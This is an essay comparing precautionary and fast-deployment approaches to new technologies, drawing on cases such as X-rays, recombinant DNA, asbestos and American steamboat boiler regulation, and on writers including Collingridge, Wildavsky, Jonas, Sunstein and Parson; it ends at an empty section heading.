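# Precaution and Fast Deployment in the History of New Technologies

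## What precaution and fast deployment mean

People who introduce a new technology seldom know all the harm it can do. They can deploy it fast, putting it into wide use and dealing with harm as it appears, or take precaution by holding it back while they find out whether a suspected danger is real. Doctors began using X-rays quickly. Monville and Dondelinger (2025), in *Rectification*, date the first diagnostic X-ray in the United States to 3 February 1896, about four weeks after newspapers announced the discovery. Scientists were more cautious with recombinant DNA, which they make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Before anyone had been harmed by such experiments, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of them.

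Writers on technology policy draw opposite lessons from such cases. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

### The terms

*Fast deployment* means putting a technology into wide use before anyone understands its harms, and correcting them as they appear. For example, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean up their exhaust.

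*Precaution* means limiting or delaying an activity because someone suspects harm, before anyone has proved it. In September 1854 the physician John Snow suspected that a public water pump in Broad Street, London, was spreading cholera, and he recommended removing its handle. The authorities did so the next day, although most experts of the time believed that cholera travelled through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce that he had found the bacterium until thirty years later. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories of hazards, stresses that removing the handle by mistake would only have made some Londoners fetch water elsewhere, whereas failing to act if Snow was right would have led to more deaths.

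A *moratorium* is an agreed temporary halt to a defined activity. In 1974, Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause two types of recombinant DNA experiment, rather than the whole field, until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the resulting moratorium.

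Precaution and fast deployment can both go wrong. A *missed warning* is credible early evidence of harm that led to no action. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but the British government did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998. By then, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to the European Environment Agency.

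A *false alarm* is a restriction on something whose supposed danger later evidence shows was not real. Firm examples are hard to find. The agency's editors asked industry representatives for some but ended up with only possible ones, such as the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea. This is weak evidence about how common false alarms are, because the editors had set out to collect well-known hazards. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* uses a broader category, regulatory "false positives", which also includes heavy regulation of minor risks.

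*Latency* is the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm. It is hours for cholera and decades for asbestos. *Reversibility* is how far people can stop and undo a harm once they notice it, and how difficult or expensive that is. Taking the handle off a contaminated water pump ends exposure to cholera from that pump at once. The harm from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the synthetic chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, is much harder to reverse. The European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the fifty years after 2001 from damage that it was too late to prevent.

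Long latency makes a harm harder to reverse. If a disease takes thirty years to develop, thirty years' worth of users have already been exposed by the time doctors see the first case, and stopping use then cannot undo their exposure.

The *cost of delay* is the benefit that people lose while a useful technology is held back. Berg and colleagues accepted this loss, writing that their proposal would postpone, and perhaps end, some scientifically worthwhile experiments. The European Environment Agency, which generally favours precaution, concedes that too much of it wastes opportunities for innovation and closes off lines of research.

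### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known argument against waiting for the facts before acting comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets the argument out in steps. To avoid a harm, someone has to know that the technology causes it or will cause it, and someone has to be able to change the technology. When a technology is new, designers and lawmakers can change it easily, but its effects are hard to predict because they depend on how people will use it, and hardly anyone has used it yet. As it spreads, its effects become visible, but other products, jobs and habits also grow up around it. By the time the need for change is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

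Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effect on social life. These effects are now well known, but changing the car would also require changing many other things.

Collingridge gave several reasons why mature technologies resist change. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers mostly remember only one, entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another. Competition also narrows the choice of designs, because rivals race to perfect the same one and stop looking for others. Experts can become dogmatic, especially when the organisations that commission their advice have a stake in the answer. In the 1930s, one leading authority's findings set a limit for safe lead exposure that turned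 out to be wrong. Size matters too, because large units with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure may be cheap to run but ruinously expensive to correct. This is why Collingridge studied nuclear power stations, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces some of the internet's lasting security problems to early design decisions. It notes that security gaps persisted as the internet became a commercial technology, even after a graduate student's computer worm drew wide press attention to them in 1988. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to AI, where generative systems were widely used before many of their risks were apparent.

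Collingridge thought there was a way out of the dilemma. He had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. In practice this favours low fixed costs, many small units rather than a few huge ones, and keeping more than one technical option available. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) recommends flexible regulation for much the same reason, but is more optimistic about prediction, and proposes studying the futures a technology might bring before it arrives.

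Croy objects to Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that are easy to correct. Easy correction costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor, so advice to choose the most correctable car would have been useless. Collingridge replied that one can judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing what problems it will meet. That seems right, since anyone can see early on that a giant dam will be harder to undo than a hundred small pumps. But it does not show that the flexibility is worth the expense, which one can't judge without at least a rough idea of how bad the mistakes may be. Croy makes the modest proposal that some of the versions of a technology under development should always be easy to correct.

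*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but weaker than its starkest statements imply, because a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. The novelty of the harm may matter more than that of the technology. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know a good deal about its exhaust. Regulators have mostly coped with such familiar hazards, though usually late. They have had far more trouble when scientists had yet to discover how the harm occurred. Scientists explained how car exhaust forms smog in sunlight only in the 1950s, and they worked out how CFCs destroy ozone in the 1970s.

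The dilemma does not favour either course, because each rests on an assumption that may be wrong. People who deploy fast assume that correction will still be possible once the harm is visible, while people who take precautions assume that early suspicion, formed when knowledge is poorest, is a good enough guide to what needs restricting.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

Precaution became an explicit policy principle in West Germany in the 1970s, when scientists and officials were trying to deal with dying forests before they were sure of the cause. According to the European Environment Agency, the German principle, called the *Vorsorgeprinzip* or "foresight principle", already required that the costs of prevention not be out of proportion to the likely benefits.

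The version of the precautionary principle that governments most often cite is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It provides that where a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective preventive measures. This is the weak form of the principle, and it requires less than both its supporters and critics tend to assume. It rules out uncertainty as a reason for delay, but a government may still argue that the threat is too small, that the measure costs too much, or that the country lacks the means, since the declaration requires states to act only according to their capabilities.

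The strong form shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out the activity, who must first show that it is safe. Suppose a company has a new solvent and the safety tests are inconclusive. Under the weak form, the company may sell the solvent unless a regulator intervenes, which the regulator may do without waiting for proof of harm. Under the strong form, the company may not sell it until better tests show that it is safe.

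Many rules fall between these two positions. At the Third North Sea Conference in 1990, governments pledged to act against substances that are poisonous, long-lasting and prone to build up in living things, even with no scientific evidence linking emissions to effects. This goes well beyond Rio, because a substance's properties are enough to justify action, but it does not require the polluter to prove anything. In American food law, the Delaney Clause for decades barred any additive that caused cancer in animals from human food, whether or not anyone had shown a danger to people.

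How much evidence should be enough is a separate question from who must supply it. The European Environment Agency describes standards ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. It calls the choice between them political, because that choice decides who bears the consequences when the judgement is wrong.

No form of the principle deals well with complete surprise. The agency distinguishes *risk*, where people know the possible harm and its probability, from *uncertainty*, where they know only the harm, and *ignorance*, where they do not know what the harm would be. CFCs fell under ignorance before 1974. The Rio wording would not have applied to them, since no one had identified a threat. A strong rule would probably have allowed them too, because their makers could have passed every test that anyone then thought to run. For such cases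 the agency recommends long-term monitoring and avoiding heavy reliance on any single technology.

### Four separate decisions

People arguing about whether to go ahead with a technology often treat four decisions as one: whether to research it, publish the results, deploy it, and scale it up. Different people make these decisions at different times, and a society can be cautious about one and fast about another.

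Research is the easiest to restrain. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes this to public funding, which gives agencies influence over what scientists do, and to the small, close-knit groups in which researchers work. When some physicists worried that new particle colliders might start a process that would destroy the Earth, experts could assess the danger before the machines ran. The article tentatively counts this as a success. Nothing terrible happened, but so little was known that the outcome might reflect either sound judgement or luck.

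Publication can settle the later decisions even if no one intends it to. Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, sent prints of his pictures to about half a dozen scientists on 1 January 1896 (Zonneveld, 2020, *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz*). He chose not to take out a patent. Within weeks, a London experimenter was trying to repeat the work from newspaper reports alone (Derham, 2026, *The great Galway x rays case 1904*). After that, no one could control whether doctors had X-rays. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, asked for a halt to certain experiments, but published their reasons in an open letter and called for more research into the hazards.

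Deployment and scaling up are easy to confuse because one often leads gradually to the other. The difference matters because a harm that is trivial when a thousand people use a product may be serious when a hundred million do, and a small deployment can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. In 2025, fully autonomous cars were on the road only in specific cities, so companies had deployed them but not yet scaled them up. With ordinary cars, there was no clear line between the two stages, because people bought cars one at a time and nobody made a single decision to put millions of them on the road.

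## The case for using a technology first and repairing the harm

Supporters of fast deployment generally accept that new technologies will injure people. They argue that using a technology, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it makes people safer than waiting for proof of safety. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the fullest version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He had already attacked the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. "Certainly the steam engine would never have survived such a test," he wrote.

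Later writers turned this into rules about the burden of proof. Max More, a philosopher who favours using technology to improve human life, drafted a rival to the precautionary principle in 2004. The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), puts the burden on whoever proposes a restriction, the reverse of strong precaution. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He accepts that some precaution may be necessary, but only after a rigorous comparison of its benefits and costs.

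In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) applies the same thinking to generative AI and other recent technologies. He argues that these technologies rarely need new statutes, because courts can apply the old general rules on fraud, injury and contract once harm occurs. He also worries that early laws protect large companies. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

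### Four arguments for fast deployment

One argument concerns how people learn about harm:

1. People discover most of a technology's faults by using it.
2. If they may not use it until someone proves it safe, they will not discover those faults.
3. So demanding proof in advance stops people from learning how to make the technology safe.

Wildavsky adds that proving the absence of harm is extremely expensive, since investigators must rule out one hypothetical danger after another. First models are seldom reliable, and later users benefit from the faults that early users found. The sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepts much of this but points out that use alone may reveal little. People have often discovered hazards only because scientists studied and monitored what was already happening.

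Wildavsky's central argument compares two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting a particular danger and preventing it, while *resilience* means being able to recover from whatever happens:

1. The harms that might happen vastly outnumber those that do, and people can seldom tell in advance which ones will.
2. Preparations against one imagined harm are often useless against another, whereas wealth, knowledge and good organisation help with almost any.
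3. So a society should put most of its effort into its general ability to recover.

In energy policy, he took this to mean relying on a variety of sources. He thought nuclear power should compete with the others, but said he would want to limit it if it were about to dominate the industry. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep more than one technical option available.

The argument from wealth is the most ambitious:

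1. Richer people and richer societies suffer less disease and fewer fatal accidents.
2. New technology makes societies richer.
3. So holding a technology back for the sake of safety may cost more lives than it saves.

In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate in *Risk and Safety* that a 15 per cent rise in income improves a 45-year-old factory worker's safety about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

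Wealth and safety are strongly correlated, but the correlation does not show how much of the safety came from leaving innovators alone. Short gives part of the credit to public health monitoring, which governments might never have set up if they had followed Wildavsky's preferences. *Ghastly Science* (Byrne and Martinez, 1989) treats "richer is safer" as part of a capitalist myth. It is also unclear how much regulation slows innovation. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes the evidence from European technology rules as mixed, but finds more consistent evidence that firms invest less when they do not know what the rules will be.

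Finally, there is an argument about whose deaths regulators notice:

1. When a new product kills someone, people can often identify the victim and blame the regulator who allowed it.
2. When a delayed product would have saved someone, nobody can identify that person.
3. So regulators will give too little weight to the cost of delay unless they make a deliberate effort to count it.

The same reasoning applies to the cost of safety rules. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book in Reason, Walter Olson considers a rule that costs consumers $50 million for each life it saves. He thinks the rule would probably cause more deaths than it prevented, because people would have spent some of that money in ways that made them safer, though no one could identify the people who died as a result. More's remedy is to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm.

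Regulators can overlook the victims of delay, which is a good reason to measure the harm delay causes, but they can also overlook the victims of fast deployment. When a hazard acts slowly, as asbestos does, it may be hard to connect a death to any particular product or decision.

### Steamboat boilers in the United States

The steam engine was Wildavsky's own example, and American steamboats provide unusually good figures for testing his argument. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that passenger travel on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, grew from about 31 million miles in 1825 to more than 1.9 billion in 1860. The boats' boilers also kept exploding, and the paper cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths across the United States between 1816 and 1848.

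At first, lawmakers did not know enough to regulate well. In 1824, after the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. The proposal lapsed when the session ended, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that members had almost no information about engines or boilers. A ban could well have been a mistake. High-pressure engines suited the western rivers, where fuel was plentiful but money and skilled workers were scarce. They also may not have been more dangerous, since up to the early 1830s explosions of lower-pressure boilers had injured more people.

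In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider the payment the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team led by Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, including blowing up test boilers in a quarry.

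Bache's team disproved several popular theories about boiler explosions. They showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out the theory that hydrogen from the water was exploding. In their experiments, adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, though some people had thought it caused a sudden surge. The team also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

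Rivermen had not foreseen that steamboat boilers would tend to explode when the water in them was low. They learned this from experience, though they did not know why it happened. Most explosions happened at or near docks because of how crews ran the boats. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. The "doctor" pump, which could supply water while the boat stood still, eventually solved the problem. It came into wide use in the years before 1852.

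Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Act required boiler inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should check. The inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The Act also tried to deter negligence through lawsuits, in which an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

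The second Act, in 1852, was much stricter. It created a federal inspection service. Inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers every year by filling them with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level. The Act also set a maximum working pressure, required safety valves and an adequate water supply, and had inspectors license engineers and pilots.

The table covers the western rivers and combines Langlois and colleagues' yearly accident rates with their estimates of distance travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table leaves out 1838, the year of the *Moselle* disaster and the first Act, when explosions killed 282 people.

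| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1831–1837, before the first Act | 49 | 453 | 19 |
| 1839–1845, after the first Act | 61 | 450 | 8 |
| 1846–1852, up to the second Act | 90 | 1,107 | 10 |
| 1853–1859, after the second Act | 41 | 467 | 3 |

Steamboat travel was becoming safer before effective regulation. Explosions per mile fell by more than half between the 1830s and the years just before the second Act. Langlois and colleagues attribute much of this decline to gradual improvements in machinery and working practice, and they found no significant effect from the 1838 Act after allowing for the trend.

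The 1852 Act had a clear effect. Projections from the earlier trend imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but there were only 47. At about 12 deaths per explosion, the difference is roughly 1,000 lives. New pumps and better gauges, which were spreading at about the same time, may account for some of the reduction.

The steamboats therefore support part of the case for fast deployment. Congress could not have written the 1852 Act in 1824, and a ban would have prevented a great deal of useful travel. But not all of the deaths were necessary to learn how to prevent explosions. Nearly 2,000 people died in explosions on the western rivers from 1837 to 1852, after Bache's team had finished its experiments. Some remedies, such as reliable glass water gauges, only became practical around 1850, but much of the knowledge already existed and did not reach the people who needed it. The Institute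 printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and a government study containing long extracts from it did not appear until 1849, when 10,000 copies were printed.

Dickinson and Thierer prefer to rely on general law after harm has occurred. The failure of the 1838 Act weakens their case too, because lawsuits deter carelessness only if victims sue and owners can pay.

### When Wildavsky would act in advance

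Wildavsky accepted precaution in some cases. According to Short, *Searching for Safety* favours anticipation when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. If only one of these is true, Wildavsky still preferred relying mainly on resilience, because badly informed prevention can do more harm than good. Neither condition held for steamboats in 1824, but both held in 1852, so the success of the second Act fits his theory.

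He also made an exception for disasters. In his 1979 letter he was willing to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occurred. Wildavsky and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

More and Thierer set narrower conditions for restrictions. *The Proactionary Principle* gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, but considers restrictions only when a harm is both reasonably likely and severe. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer makes an exception for concrete, near-term threats. An unlikely catastrophe fifty years away could fail both tests, though it is the kind of danger that worried Wildavsky and Weiner.

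### Errors that people cannot survive or notice

A society can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors and notices them. Steamboat boiler explosions met both conditions because they killed people immediately but left other boats running. Asbestos was much harder to learn from because the diseases it causes usually appear decades after exposure.

Wildavsky's own "rule of sacrifice" has the same limit. Under this rule, a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, which assumes that a mistake will destroy only a part. Short warns that backups don't protect a system if they can all fail together, and that environmental damage may become irreversible. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society without asking whether the people harmed by the errors are the ones who benefit.

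Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress, largely agrees with Wildavsky but makes an exception for catastrophic risks. He thinks the worse the possible outcome, the more people need to analyze and plan beforehand. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) found that resilience and formal risk analysis were about equally suitable for such threats, so there is no strong reason to rely on resilience alone.

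One reply is that people are very bad at predicting catastrophes. The science journalist Ronald Bailey (2023) lists several failed forecasts in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. These examples are good reasons to distrust confident predictions of doom, but they are weaker evidence that the risks were not real. Russell's odds gave humanity a one in four chance, so its survival does not show that he was wrong. A list like this also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to compile it.

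A better reply is that starting small can make errors survivable. Bailey quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued in 2023 for deploying less powerful AI systems first, so that developers could learn from them and avoid having only one chance to get things right. This works if small trials reveal the same faults as full-scale use. It would not have worked for CFCs, because no small trial would have released enough to thin the ozone layer noticeably.

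The Collingridge dilemma also applies to Wildavsky's exception for catastrophes. Someone would have to judge whether an error was recoverable while the technology was still new, which is when Wildavsky trusted predictions least.

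## The case for caution in advance, and for fitting caution to the hazard

Wildavsky was willing to act in advance against errors that people could not survive, but he treated such errors as exceptions. Writers who favour precaution think modern technology makes irreparable errors common enough to justify caution as a general policy. Other writers would fit caution to the hazard, restricting some technologies tightly and others hardly at all.

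### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution its best-known philosophical defence in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally agree that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term. His argument runs roughly as follows:

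1. Modern technology can affect people far into the future, and could even end human life.
2. People's power to cause such effects exceeds their ability to predict them.
3. Nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, or with its essential nature.
4. So when forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, people should act on the worse one.

Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear". He thought people discover what they want to protect by imagining its loss, because "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." People already feared nuclear war. Jonas worried more about slow disasters, caused by growth in production, consumption and population, that would mainly harm people not yet born. He believed the living had a duty to imagine such disasters vividly enough to feel afraid.

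He also defended people whose warnings do not come true. In a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, he argued that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be unjust to mock them later if things turn out well. This partly answers Bailey's list of failed predictions, since a warning that leads people to remove a danger will look mistaken afterwards. But someone still has to show that people acted on the warning and that their action prevented the harm, because otherwise no outcome could count against a pessimist.

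Jonas's rule is hard to apply because it covers any possible catastrophe, however improbable. People can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any decision, including rejecting a technology. A ban on some virus research might prevent a laboratory accident, but it might also delay the vaccine for the next pandemic. Nobody can say which forecast to act on without at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

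Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts this absolute duty with the legal precautionary principle, which he considers too weak for dangers on this scale. The legal principle treats uncertainty as temporary, so governments can adjust their measures as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought some uncertainty would never go away. One advantage of the legal principle is that governments can lift a restriction if the alarm behind it turns out to be false.

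### The lessons of missed warnings

Unlike Jonas, who argued from principle, the European Environment Agency drew on history, taking twelve lessons from the fourteen case studies in its 2001 collection. In 2013 it published a second volume covering hazards such as leaded petrol, mercury and second-hand tobacco smoke.

Most of the twelve lessons are about studying technologies rather than stopping them. The agency wants governments to monitor health and the environment for decades, look for gaps in scientific knowledge, consult workers and local people as well as specialists, and keep regulators independent of the industries they regulate. It also wants them to examine a technology's claimed benefits as closely as its risks. Only the last lesson is mainly about acting sooner. In it, the agency says authorities should reduce potential harm once they have reasonable grounds for concern, rather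 than keep putting off action for further analysis.

The European Environment Agency found that in most of the 2001 cases, misplaced certainty that a product was harmless helped to delay prevention. Costs also contributed to delay, because prevention usually costs identifiable people money soon, whereas the harm from inaction comes later and falls on people who are harder to identify. Others claim the opposite bias, that regulators notice only the victims of products they approve. Both biases probably exist, and which is stronger may depend on how quickly the harm appears.

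In the second volume, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its own product from 1925 until the 1970s. More recently, the European Union spent only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards. As Short pointed out, using a technology may reveal little about its hazards if nobody pays to look for them.

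Authorities did sometimes act quickly once they had strong evidence of harm to people. For three hazards, including a hormone drug for pregnant women and a pesticide that lowered sperm counts, four to seven cases were enough to prompt action. These harms stood out because they were unusual. A product that slightly raised the rate of a common disease could injure far more people before any doctor noticed.

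These histories are better evidence about the harm caused by acting late than about the results of acting early. Only five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action, such as France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho. In many of the others, the early warning came from people the product was already injuring. Such cases support careful monitoring from the first day of use, but they do not show that anyone could have recognised the danger before the product was in use.

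### Catastrophes that allow no second attempt

Asbestos killed a great many people, but the survivors could learn from it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considers disasters that would leave nobody able to learn. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover as an existential catastrophe.

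Bostrom argues that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the first failure. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He doubts they will do enough. Nobody has lived through such a disaster, so people may fear it too little. And because prevention would protect everyone, each country is tempted to leave the cost to others.

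Ord's main illustration is an incident on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. American warships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. Its captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board this one, and he refused.

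Nobody knows whether the captain would have fired, or how the United States would have responded. But the incident shows why survival is weak evidence of safety. Someone who looked only at the outcome would count the crisis as a success for nuclear deterrence, although that outcome may have depended on which submarine Arkhipov was travelling in.

Trial and error can also fail for rare disasters that humanity would survive. Ord made this point about COVID-19, which he did not consider an existential threat, in an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). He said that learning from mistakes only really works while people can still feel the sting.

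Ord and Bostrom make a convincing case that people cannot learn about extinction by trial and error. Their argument does not show that foresight will work, or that any particular technology carries a risk of extinction. Bostrom does not favour strong precaution. He thinks the sound part of the precautionary principle is that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the risk later turns out not to have been real. He warns that fixed rules about who bears the burden of proof can easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

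### Sunstein's objection and the replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection to strong precaution. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects it because it "leads in no direction at all":

1. Strong precaution forbids people to create a risk unless they can show that it is acceptable.
2. Regulation creates risks, and so does doing nothing.
3. So strong precaution forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

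Suppose the company's new solvent, whose safety tests were inconclusive, would replace an older one that damages workers' livers. A rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid regulators both to allow the new solvent and to ban it, because it may turn out to be dangerous and a ban would leave workers breathing the old one.

One reply is that few official documents contain such a rule. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects to the strong version, which he notes is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. His objection does not apply to the weak version in the Rio declaration, because that version does not forbid anyone to take a risk.

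Supporters of the strong version could also apply it only to new activities. It would then clearly require keeping the new solvent off the market. But it would leave the old solvent in use merely because it came first, even if the new one were probably safer.

The European Environment Agency's definition of the principle asks governments to consider the pros and cons of action and inaction, and who would bear them. This avoids the paralysis, but it brings the agency close to the position of its critic Sunstein (2005), whose *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* recommends balancing costs against benefits. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and what it should do about harms that nobody can quantify.

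A hostile review of Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in the magazine *America* places him on the side of industry and cites more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins. If that figure is right, it is a strong reason to regulate those toxins, but it does not explain how someone applying strong precaution would choose between two risky options.

Jonas's rule is less vulnerable to the objection because it ranks threats to humanity's existence above all other risks. It fails to guide a choice only when every available course carries such a threat.

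### Which risks people have managed well

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the legal scholar Edward Parson, examines which risks industrial democracies have managed well since the 1970s. Like Collingridge, Parson looks at both knowledge and control, but he finds that strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other. The table summarises his account.

| Hazard | Knowledge of the harm | Means of control | How well managed |
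|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pollutants, even from new machines | Good | Ordinary regulation | Well, though usually late |
| Rare disasters in complex systems, such as nuclear plants and airliners | Limited | Strong | Well |
| Possible catastrophes from scientific experiments | Very poor | Strong | Apparently well, perhaps by luck |
| Newly discovered kinds of harm, such as damage to the ozone layer | Poor at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Slowly and with much dispute |
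| Harms that depend on how people respond, such as those from smartphones | Poor | Weak, because the problem lies in many people's behaviour | With difficulty |
| Loosely defined fields, such as nanotechnology and AI | Poor | Weak, because rules are hard to aim | With difficulty |

Nuclear power is the most surprising of the successes Parson describes, since Collingridge considered it the clearest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not predict every way a reactor might fail, so they built in several layers of protection. There were also few plants, their operators were technically competent, and people were so afraid of them that hardly anyone opposed strict controls.

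Parson counts no radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident and practically none among the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident, although he reports that the evacuation at Fukushima killed about fifty ill and elderly people. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and he cites a projection of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010. He accepts that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters. He also thinks that controls on nuclear waste and on material that could be used in weapons are still inadequate.

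The hazards in the lower half of the table are harder to manage for different reasons. Scientists often disagree at first about a new kind of harm, and companies that profit from the product can exploit the disagreement. People's responses can undo a safety or environmental measure. For example, when cars use less fuel, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. When a field is loosely defined, lawmakers may restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. For example, scientists easily avoided clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

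Parson thinks governments should be readier to impose controls early, including on some research, where waiting for better knowledge would be too dangerous. Because governments would often get the details wrong, he thinks they should let expert bodies tighten or loosen those controls as evidence arrives. He admits this would transfer some power from elected politicians to experts.

### Staged release and scheduled review

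*Staged release* means introducing a technology in steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before. Companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, before they may sell it widely. This lets people learn from use, as fast deployment does, while limiting how many people a mistake can hurt, as precaution does.

How much a stage reveals depends on its size and length. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one victim. A two-year trial would not reveal a disease that takes thirty years to develop. Staged release is therefore best at catching harms that are fairly common and appear quickly. Regulators also need to decide beforehand which results would stop the release, because more people come to depend on the product at every stage.

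*Scheduled review* applies the same idea to restrictions. Authorities impose a limit while they are uncertain and set a date to review it. The European Union's 2002 food safety law comes close to this. When officials have identified a possible danger but the science remains uncertain, they may take provisional measures until they can assess the danger more fully. The European Environment Agency notes that the World Trade Organization's rules on food safety and on animal and plant health also allow provisional measures.

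A provisional rule can last indefinitely if nobody has a reason to review it. An expiry date helps, because the rule's supporters then have to argue for renewing it. But a review will achieve little unless someone has been collecting evidence in the meantime, and a ban that stops all research may prevent scientists from finding the evidence that would justify lifting it.

### What waiting is worth

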